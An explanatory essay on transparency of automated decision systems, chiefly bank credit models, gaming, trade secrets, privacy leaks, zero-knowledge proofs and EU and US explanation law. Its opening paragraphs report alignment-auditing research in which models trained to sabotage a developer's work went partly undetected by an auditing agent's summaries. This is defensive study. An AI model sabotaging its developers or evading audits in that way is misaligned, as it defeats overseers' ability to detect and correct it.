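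The researchers did have about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote and did, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Such access would make investigations more informative, but also longer.

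AI agents can reduce auditors' work, though they still need skilled supervision. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that held hundreds of conversations at once found seven of the ten behaviours researchers had planted. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an agent five models to audit. The models' developers had trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. The agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the human correctly classified all five models within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the clearest evidence against the other two was lost among the many other transcripts. The human found that evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide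 what it was doing, so a subtler one could have taken much longer to catch.

People who can do this work are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the rapid growth of audit providers among the most urgent needs, and suggests that firms form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise. It also proposes four levels of assurance, with auditors relying less at each level on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Access has started to improve. Four major AI companies gave METR more direct access to private information than in earlier evaluations, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

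An analyst with ordinary statistical training and access to the model and data could repeat most of the Rotterdam tests on a laptop. A regulator with few specialists therefore has a practical reason to prefer that banks use small models, since it could audit many of them in the time it would take to audit one language model.

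## Gaming, trade secrets, privacy and security as reasons to withhold

A bank that refuses to let an auditor examine its loan system usually says that applicants would game the rules, rivals would copy them, past borrowers would lose their privacy, or criminals would learn how to evade the checks. All of these can happen, but the system contains many kinds of information, and a good reason to withhold the exact approval cut-off may not justify withholding how often the system is wrong.

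### What it takes to game a rule

Gaming means changing how one looks to a system in order to get a favourable decision that one doesn't deserve. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that people can do this in only a narrow range of situations. In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg set out four conditions, and disclosure seriously increases gaming only if all of them hold:

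1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns a feature that people can change enough to alter the decision.
3. Changing it is worth the cost to them.
4. The change makes them look more deserving without making them so.

The bank's card has two features to test.

| Condition | Late payment in the past year | Debts above 40% of income |
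|---|---|---|
| Imperfect stand-in for "will repay" | Yes | Yes |
| Applicant can change it | Only by waiting | Yes |
| Change is worth the cost | Sometimes, but she goes up to a year without the loan | Yes, if someone will lend to her privately |
| No real improvement | Doubtful, since a year of paying on time is evidence of reliability | Depends how she does it |

The late payment is hard to game, but the debt rule is easier. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 and owes 13,000, or 43% of her income. She borrows 1,000 from her sister, pays her recorded debts down to 12,000 and gets the loan, although she still owes 13,000 in all. If she had paid off the 1,000 from her wages, the form would have changed in the same way, but her total debt would have fallen to 12,000.

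The bank could keep the 40% figure secret, but then honest applicants would not know how much debt to pay off. It could also use a better measure, such as average debt over six months, which would force her to keep her sister's money for much longer. Cofone and Strandburg give a similar example of a charity that wants employees committed to community service. Almost anyone can volunteer for ten hours to impress an employer, but few people will volunteer ten hours a week for five years unless they care about it, so the stricter test is both more accurate and harder to game.

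In exceptional cases, an accurate system can be easy to game. If the police identify gang members by watching who enters a secret hideout, the method may be very accurate until the gang finds out and moves. The gang can break the link between the hideout and membership whenever it likes. A decision-maker who claims that an accurate system is easy to game should therefore have to explain why the link it relies on is so easy to break.

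Applicants can also use a published rule to correct mistakes. If the applicant whose transfers to her sister looked like loan repayments knew that the bank estimated debts from statements, she could label the transfers as gifts. Such corrections let the bank approve people it would otherwise have wrongly refused. A bank that counts only the undeserved approvals that result from gaming will overstate the harm of disclosure.

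Applicants cannot change the system's objective, the kind of model, the training data or their own age, so fear of gaming gives the bank no reason to withhold information about any of them.

### When secrecy makes gaming worse

Keeping a rule secret doesn't stop people from guessing it. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) cite the abundant online advice on improving credit scores and a German campaign that collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. They ask whether a bank that expects some gaming does better by publishing its rule or leaving applicants to work it out.

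Suppose people who score 60 or more will repay and everyone else will default. Any applicant can add up to 10 points through cosmetic changes, such as holding several credit cards. The bank knows this, so it sets its cut-off at 70. If it publishes the cut-off, everyone with a score from 60 to 69 moves up to 70 and gets a loan. Nobody below 60 can reach 70, so the bank makes no mistakes.

If the cut-off is secret, applicants might guess 68 when it is actually 70. Those with scores from 60 to 67 raise them to 68 and stop, those with 68 or 69 do nothing, and the bank refuses them all. The guess is wrong about only two scores, 68 and 69, but good borrowers at all ten scores from 60 to 69 lose their loans.

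Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when applicants adapt to their guess, and the second is the share when they adapt to the real rule. In the example, the second term is zero and the first is the share of applicants who score from 60 to 69. The difference can be negative, because a wrong guess may happen to cancel out a fault in the bank's rule. But Ghalme and colleagues proved that it is positive under a certain condition, and found in experiments, including some on a large set of loan requests, that it can be quite large. Secrecy most harmed people with few social connections, who have fewer acquaintances' results to learn from.

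The result assumes that the bank has already accounted for gaming. If the bank had set the cut-off at 60 and published it, people scoring 50 to 59 would have raised their scores to 60, received loans and defaulted. So the result supports publishing a rule only after redesigning it for applicants who know it.

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), reaches a similar conclusion with a model of hiring. It identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by making its algorithm transparent, and in some cases the algorithm's predictions also improve. For example, a firm could announce that it values a skill, and applicants could then learn it. Applicants are not always better off, since they may all have to work harder to compete for the same number of jobs. Carnegie Mellon University, where three of the four authors worked, notes that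 the study did not address privacy or competition, which are separate reasons for secrecy.

### Trade secrets and the incentive to invent

The economic case for trade secrecy is that it gives developers the time they need to earn back what they spent. If rivals could copy a new credit model on the day it was released, they could undercut its developer, and fewer firms would pay to build such models.

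This argument justifies a limited period of secrecy. Suppose a developer spends $2 million on a credit model and earns an extra $1 million a year while rivals lack it. Two years of secrecy cover the cost. If half of all such projects fail, each success also has to cover the cost of one failure, so secrecy has to last four years in total. Secrecy after that adds to profits but isn't needed to make the investment worthwhile.

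Rivals eventually end the secrecy around most products by taking them apart or inventing something similar. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this check often fails for decision systems. For example, a rival trying to copy a bank's lending model cannot buy the bank's loan decisions, which are spread over thousands of applicants, and it lacks the bank's lending records. The bank may have spent very little on those records, because it collected them in the ordinary course of lending, so the difficulty of copying the model is a poor guide to how much the bank invested in it.

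The case for trade secrecy is weaker still for systems the public pays for. A city that builds its own welfare model has no sales to protect. If it hires a firm to design one, the contract can cover the firm's costs and pay it more to disclose the model. Secrecy is easier to justify when the city buys a finished product that the firm also sells to others. Even then, the firm may be able to rely on patents, copyright or its head start instead.

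Secrecy also hinders innovation because rivals cannot improve on systems they cannot examine. Cofone and Strandburg add that markets reward good products only when buyers can judge quality, and the public cannot easily judge a secret decision system. They would give trade secrecy the most weight for accurate systems, which probably required substantial investment, and almost none for inaccurate ones. This ranking is sensible, though some inaccurate systems must also have been expensive to develop.

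### What explanations reveal about people and models

A model can reveal information about the people whose records trained it. Suppose one branch of a decision tree covers people over 60 in a particular village who have two loans, and only one past borrower fits. If the bank publishes the tree and that branch predicts certain default, the borrower's neighbours can work out that he defaulted. The bank could prevent this by merging any branch that covers fewer than, say, 50 people. When it shows an applicant an example of "someone like you who was approved", it should invent the person rather than copy a real borrower's record.

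Neural networks can leak in a less obvious way, because they often fit their training examples more closely than new ones. Someone who already has a man's financial details could enter them and see how confident the model is. Suppose it is extremely confident about 50% of the records it trained on and 10% of other records. If the snooper thought there was an even chance that the man had borrowed from this bank, an extremely confident answer raises that to

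0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 83%

Explaining a model's decisions gives more numbers to compare to anyone trying to find out whose records were used to train it. For a lender's model, the harm depends on the lender, because it is sensitive to reveal that someone borrowed from a firm that serves people in financial trouble. But withholding explanations does not make the records safe. Rotterdam, for example, released its training data by accident.

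A rival can also copy a model from its answers. A weighted sum of 20 inputs has 21 unknown numbers (the weights and the constant), so 21 well-chosen applications with exact scores are enough to solve for all of them. With Shapley values as an explanation, a single application can reveal a linear model's weights. Anyone who knows the average of each input can get its weight by dividing its Shapley value by the difference between the applicant's value and that average, as long as none of the applicant's values is exactly average. A large language model has far too many parameters to recover this way, although a rival could train its own model to imitate the answers.

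Explaining decisions is risky mainly when someone can submit thousands of applications and collect an explanation for each. A refused applicant who receives one letter poses little threat. A bank can deal with the risk by checking identities and limiting queries, and still explain its decisions to the people they affect.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold a model's parameters than to withhold a description of how the company protects them, because attackers who have the parameters can search much faster for inputs that fool the model. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that eight of 13 AI companies disclosed their measures against theft of their models. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information.

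### Why the bank's own judgement is not enough

The bank knows the most about the harm that disclosure would do, but it also has the most to gain from exaggerating that harm. Cofone and Strandburg treat this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, which can arise when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who cannot see everything the agent does. They treat the public as the principal and a private bank as its agent for some purposes, because laws such as those against discrimination require the bank to serve public aims as well as its own.

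The bank's interests can diverge from applicants' interests when it designs the system. It loses money on every borrower who defaults, but it may barely notice when it refuses someone who would have repaid. Their interests can diverge again when somebody asks to see the results, because disclosure could embarrass the bank or lead to a lawsuit against it, while most of the benefits go to applicants and the public.

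Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with information that carries little risk: the share of each group that gets each decision, and the rates of each type of error in each group. A single accuracy figure can hide a lot. In one of their examples, a system is wrong 10% of the time overall, but 3% of the time for one group and 35% for the other. (The second group would then be about 22% of the people.) Two groups can also have the same error rate and very different errors, as in this invented example:

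| Per 1,000 applicants | Wrongly approved | Wrongly refused | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Born abroad | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The bank is wrong about one applicant in ten in both groups, but its mistakes mostly help the first group and hurt the second. This table does not mention debts or late payments, so applicants cannot use it to game the system. A competitor could not rebuild the model from it either.

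Depending on the results in the table, the bank would take on further duties in stages. If errors differ sharply between groups, or fall mostly on one side without an obvious social reason, the bank would have to justify the pattern. Some patterns are justifiable. For example, a food assistance programme should perhaps make more mistakes in favour of applicants, because going hungry is worse than receiving help one didn't qualify for. If the bank has no good answer, it would have to disclose more, such as how it chose the training data and what it told the model to predict. At that stage, the risk of gaming is a weaker reason to withhold information, since the bank will have to change the model anyway.

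The pattern of errors can also help show whether the bank's excuses are credible. If a lender already approves many people who default, and does little about it, its claim that disclosure would let undeserving applicants through is not very convincing.

There are two places where I would expect even error rates to need some care, and both have simple remedies.

Publishing error rates by group can cause harm when a group is small or when people can join it at will. If only three of a bank's applicants came from a certain country, publishing that group's error rates could expose them, so the bank should combine small groups. If an insurer published a table showing that it misses most false claims below $500, cheats would know how much to claim. Publishing error rates by country of birth doesn't carry this second risk, because people can't change where they were born.

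### Missing outcomes and the burden of measuring

One objection is that the bank may not know its error rates. It can see which borrowers defaulted, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fill in the "wrongly refused" column.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that a decision-maker who cannot estimate an important system's error rates at all has failed a minimum standard. They add that refusal rates by group can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid, and that a duty to report errors would push firms to collect the missing information. Their first reply is too harsh on lenders, who normally don't find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Refusal rates are also weaker evidence than error rates, since two groups may differ in the share of their members who can afford a loan. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore let the bank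 rebut the suspicion raised by unequal refusal rates.

The third reply is the most persuasive, because the bank can pay to get the missing information. Suppose it approves 200 randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise have refused, 30% of them default, and each default costs it $5,000. The experiment costs $300,000, less the interest that the other 140 pay, and the bank learns that about 70% of the people it refuses would have repaid. A large lender could afford this, but a small one might need to pool its results with others.

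Another objection is that error rates are burdensome to calculate. Cofone and Strandburg answer that developers already hold test data and measure performance, so they can estimate error rates more easily than anyone else and should publish their methods along with the estimates. They would make developers calculate the rates and deployers obtain them, so a small bank would not have to test a model it bought. The estimates will still be rough for small groups. If the model is wrong about 4 of 20 people, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%, and the bank should report that range.

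### How much secrecy companies choose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index can show how much companies withhold by choice. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 34 indicators concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects.

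Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, agreed 89.4% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 41, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above the 37 of 2023. The fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 index kept only nine indicators the same, made several others stricter, and added four companies that scored poorly (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

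Some companies did become more secretive, however. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The differences between companies are more informative than the trend. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM, DeepSeek and Alibaba all make text models whose parameters anyone can download, yet DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. IBM received all 34 points on the indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, while Mistral received none. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives.

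That conclusion is right about what is technically possible, but IBM may have had less to lose from disclosure than other companies. It told the researchers that its model cost about $10 million to build, and it sells mainly to businesses, which may value disclosure more than consumers do. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may see computing power as a competitive advantage. They also found that companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

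The reasons companies gave for not taking part did not concern gaming, trade secrets, privacy or security. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The second reason is particularly weak, since the three highest scorers all focus on business customers.

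Developers can release a model's parameters and still withhold information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the parameters, data and training code. The consortium had public funding, so it did not need secrecy to recover its costs.

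### Disclosing part of a system

Even when the bank has a good reason to withhold some information, it can often disclose the rest. Cofone and Strandburg discuss several ways to do this, each suited to a different reader.

A coarse description gives the system's purpose, main inputs and general method. It is safe to publish and easy to produce, and the public would learn from it that the bank estimates debts from bank statements. But a promise of "fairness" in such a description does not show whether the training data favoured one group. Information about the data is more useful for judging that. If the bank reports that only 2% of its past borrowers were born abroad, a reader has reason to doubt the model's predictions for applicants born abroad, and competitors gain little from the figure.

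Redacted code shows the structure of a program without its sensitive parts. The bank's card might read "subtract [hidden] points for a late payment, subtract [hidden] points for high debt, approve at [hidden] points". A regulator could confirm that the card does not mention birthplace. The applicant would learn which facts counted against her, but because the bank hid the numbers to prevent gaming, she could not tell that fixing either one would be enough to qualify honestly.

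In a confidential review, an expert sees everything and publishes only conclusions. The expert could work for a regulator, an auditing firm or a court that orders the parties to keep the material secret. This works well against copying and gaming, because neither competitors nor applicants see the details. But the reviewer is another agent whom the public cannot fully observe. An auditor whom the bank chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it, so Cofone and Strandburg advise paying attention to how auditors are funded. They also suggest that people who represent a group, such as a union's members, should perhaps owe it a legal duty of loyalty.

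A regulator can combine these methods in phases. The bank might first publish its error rates and a description of its data, then show the redacted code to researchers if the error rates look suspicious, and open the full model to a confidential reviewer if the researchers find a problem. The bank then discloses its most sensitive information only when there is evidence that somebody needs it.

### Proving a claim without showing the model

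A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. It could let the bank prove that a risk value came from its approved model while keeping the parameters secret, even from a reviewer. In outline, it works like this:

1. The bank runs its parameters through a function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work back from the code to the parameters, and the bank cannot find different parameters that would match it.
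2. When the model scores an applicant, the software writes out the calculation as a long list of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications.
3. The software produces a proof that every step is correct and that the calculation used the parameters behind the published code. To do so, it has to answer random challenges that a false calculation would probably fail.
4. The applicant's representative checks the proof with a short program.

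If a false calculation had a 50% chance of passing each challenge, its chance of passing all 40 would be 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

Such proofs would stop a bank from showing the regulator one model and using another on applicants. The bank could also prove facts about the model's behaviour, such as that changing the birthplace altered fewer than 10 decisions in a set of 10,000 test applications. But a proof covers only the calculation, so, like a log, it cannot show that a debt figure was wrong or why the model treats that figure as it does.

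The computing needed to produce a proof depends largely on the number of steps in the model's calculation. A scorecard with 20 factors needs about 20 multiplications, and the Rotterdam welfare model needed at most 4,500 comparisons. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token, or 700 billion for a reply of 100 tokens. Producing a proof also takes far more computing than running the model. If it took 10,000 times as much, to pick an illustrative figure, a scorecard that runs in a millionth of a second would need a hundredth of a second for its proof, while a language model that replies in ten seconds would need more than a day on the same machine.

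The bank could save money by proving only a random sample of its decisions, as long as the regulator picks the sample after the bank has made the decisions. If the bank used the wrong model for 1% of applicants, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Proving 300 decisions would take three seconds for the scorecard but almost a year on one machine for the language model, so for the language model a regulator would do better to send an inspector who can examine it in confidence.

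## What the law requires, by kind of system and audience

A bank that refuses to disclose how its loan system works may be breaking the law, depending on where it operates and who is asking. An applicant who is denied a loan has a right to an explanation under European law and to specific reasons under American law, but neither entitles her to the model itself. Regulators, researchers and the public have separate rights, some of which have not yet taken effect.

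If nobody can fully explain a model, a company can still comply with a law that requires only information the company can supply without understanding the model's inner workings. A law that requires reasons the company cannot give without that understanding in effect bars such models. The problem does not arise under a law that concerns something else, such as whether customers know they are talking to a machine.

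### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found her credit too poor.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires this for automated decisions. The company appealed, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the information she had received did not let her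 understand how the company had arrived at her score.

The ruling was final, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went to court again. The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should hand over, and the expert listed:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
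- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert added a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check that this information was true. She had good reason to check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed very good credit, yet she had been refused on the basis of an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

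The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required and got an answer on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK first won in court.

### Why a formula is not an explanation

The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. It reasoned that people cannot properly use their GDPR right to contest certain automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. Scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, one of the introductory passages that help to interpret a law.

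Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the Court also ruled that complex calculations do not excuse a company from the duty.

The court suggested that telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The bank could then write to our applicant: "We used your income of 30,000, debts of 13,000 and one late payment. With debts of 12,000 or less, we would have approved the loan." The GDPR separately entitles her to see and check her data, so she could point out that she owes only 11,000. The bank could write such a letter as easily for an opaque model, such as a neural network, as for a scorecard, because it only has to rerun the model with a different debt figure.

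The words "actually applied" still exclude some explanations. For example, LIME's simpler model can imply a rule that the bank did not use, as it did for the applicant with two problems. The Court did not discuss particular explanation methods, but it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference between the result it had reported to CK and the result of its real assessment.

A single what-if statement may not always be enough. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press summary from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A bank that mentions the effect of a person's debt but leaves out their birthplace, when it was equally decisive, has not met this requirement. National courts will have to decide how much explanation is enough. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* reports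 that, before this ruling, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted the general weights of the factors across all cases. That now looks insufficient, because the Court of Justice says the explanation must also cover the result in the person's own case.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

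This takes the decision away from the party with the most to gain from secrecy, and it is a form of the confidential review described earlier. The court will often need an expert who can run the model to check whether the company's explanation is true, and somebody has to pay for that.

### The other rights of a refused borrower

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice read this broadly, so that a credit agency's score itself counts as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if a loan officer seriously weighs the whole file, the refusal may fall outside the rule. Other laws cover more of these cases:

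| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A machine decides alone, or the lender draws strongly on its score | The procedure and principles applied to her data | In force |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit check involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision | National laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
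| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A high-risk AI system's output is a basis for a decision with serious effects | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | In force on paper, but probably with little effect before December 2027 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit or worsens its terms | The specific main reasons | In force, but the regulator has withdrawn its guidance on complex models |

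The AI Act regulates AI systems by risk, and it classes credit assessment as high-risk, along with uses in hiring, education and policing. Article 86 can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It is less clear how large a part the AI must have played, because the article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" the AI's output, while the recital, reproduced by Springlex, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it.

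The timing is also unclear. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments that moved most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, but it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without them there is little for the right to apply to. A lawyer could argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses is enough for the right to apply, and no court has yet settled the point.

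For loans, Article 86 may matter little even then, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive governs loans. Górski also expects courts to interpret the directive with help from the GDPR, which uses similar language. If so, the Court's approach to complex models in CK's case should apply under both laws. Article 86 should matter more to a job applicant whose file a recruiter reads alongside an AI score, because the GDPR's right may not cover her and no credit law does.

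India's privacy law doesn't go this far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the law entitles people to a summary of their data and its processing, but not to any information about a decision.

### Old systems may stay outside the AI Act

The Omnibus (EUR-Lex) attributes the delay to a lack of technical standards and of national authorities to enforce the rules. It also keeps an exemption for systems already in use. If the bank puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Before the amendments passed, Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, warned that this exemption could let some of the most sensitive systems escape the Act permanently.

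The exemption is narrower for government. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody redesigns them. A welfare model like Rotterdam's would therefore come under the Act eventually, while a bank's model of the same age might not. The bank's exemption depends largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. If it does not, the bank could replace every parameter each month and remain exempt. Either way, the applicant would keep her rights under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

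### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, by contrast, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the main reasons or tell her how to get them. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be factors its system actually scored, even if she cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. If the system penalised her for typing her name in capital letters, the lender would have to tell her.

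The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, explained what this means for machine learning in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). A lender could not defend itself by saying its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", and it could not use a model so complex that the lender was unable to give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders could use explanations computed afterwards only if they could check that those explanations were accurate, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for some models.

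The CFPB withdrew that circular in May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency said that it now issues guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and that it is cutting back enforcement. The notice raises no specific objection to the circular on complex models. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a summary by the American consumer law group NCLC, goes slightly too far in stating that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents, since a footnote criticises a 2023 opinion about fees.

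It is therefore unclear whether the CFPB still says that an algorithm's complexity is no excuse for failing to give reasons. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB repeated this position on 5 May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". The number and contents closely resemble those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so the report may be mistaken, and a lender should not rely on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on either circular. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not list this duty among the main changes. A court could still reject the excuse based on the Act and the regulation.

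The duty also leaves lenders some choice about which reasons to give. Which factor counts most can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, as the earlier example with two baselines showed. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one comparison, such as with the average applicant or with applicants who only just qualified. Two lenders with the same model could therefore lawfully give the same person different main reasons.

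The applicant may also learn less than she would in Europe. The lender must name the factors but does not have to explain how or why they counted against her, so it could write "debts too high for income" without mentioning the 40% limit. But the American duty applies to every refusal, including one that a loan officer makes without a computer.

### What a lender needs from its supplier

A bank that buys a model needs information from the developer to explain it. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as the bank, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits and, where applicable, give the information needed to explain its output. These requirements apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

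*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a way to meet it. The developer would attach a card to each explanation, listing the conclusions the reader can safely draw. For a refused loan, the card might say that the applicant would be approved if she increased her savings by a certain amount and did not also open a checking account. It would also give the range of savings for which this holds. The paper proves that readers cannot reliably infer anything about the model's behavior from a counterfactual, a statement of what change would alter the decision, without some such range over which it holds.

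The other example is a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a prediction of heart disease. A chart of the SHAP scores for age might rise from younger patients to older ones, although making this patient older would lower the predicted risk. This can happen because the scores of other features also change with age. To check, the card's software:

1. finds the 50 patients most similar to this one
2. changes the age of each patient while keeping everything else the same
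3. records the largest and smallest effect on the predicted risk
4. draws these limits on the chart.

The doctor can use the chart to judge how age affects similar patients only if the limits on the card are close together.

This proposal is practical because software can fill in the cards automatically, but nobody has yet tested whether they prevent misunderstandings. Even if a developer honestly states on a card that, for most applicants, the loan officer can draw no conclusion from the scores, the officer still cannot interpret the output. Whether Article 13 adapts to such a model or in effect bars it will depend largely on European technical standards, which are still being written. A developer that follows them will be presumed to comply.

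### Are these duties workable or empty?

The card's designers believe that the existing duties can work if explanations come with a statement of their limits. Górski doubts that better technical explanations would help consumers much. He argues that even if a bank handed over its source code, parameters and every explanation score, the applicant would still not know what to do. She would have a description of how a computer transformed her data, but she needs a reason that connects the facts of her case to the law, her contract and the bank's procedures.

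Górski compares the bank to a judge. People expect a judge to give a reasoned judgment, not to describe which neurons fired during the trial or what mood the judge was in. A judge who relies on an expert's report also has to say more than that the expert decided the matter, and he thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should do the same.

The comparison is helpful, but the reasons a judge or a bank gives can differ from the real cause of the decision. The bank could write a persuasive letter about the applicant's debts when her birthplace was the deciding factor, much as language models write convincing arguments for wrong answers. An appeal court can examine whether a judge's reasons support the verdict, but a refused borrower usually has no appeal court. Górski asks for a technical explanation in addition to a legal justification, and the technical explanation helps others check whether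 the justification reflects the real cause.

The two views are closer than they appear. A letter that gives the data, the bank's lending rule and a change that would have altered the result would meet most of Górski's demands, and the bank could check it by rerunning the model. His criticism applies more strongly to letters that report only scores or weights. Under current law, a bank could probably send such a letter until somebody challenged it, and CK's case shows how long a challenge can take.

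### Telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a bank's chatbot, unless this is obvious. Developers must also mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with some exceptions.

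These rules do not address technical opacity. A chatbot that is disclosed as a machine may still give an answer its developer cannot explain. But the rules are easy to follow, and customers learn from the disclosure that there may be a model whose output they should question.

### What regulators can demand from the bank

Once the high-risk rules apply, regulators will be able to ask for much more than the applicant can. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs and come with technical documentation, and the authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand source code under certain conditions. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can obtain the documentation through those authorities. These duties largely work even for models that nobody can explain, because the logs and test results remain useful.

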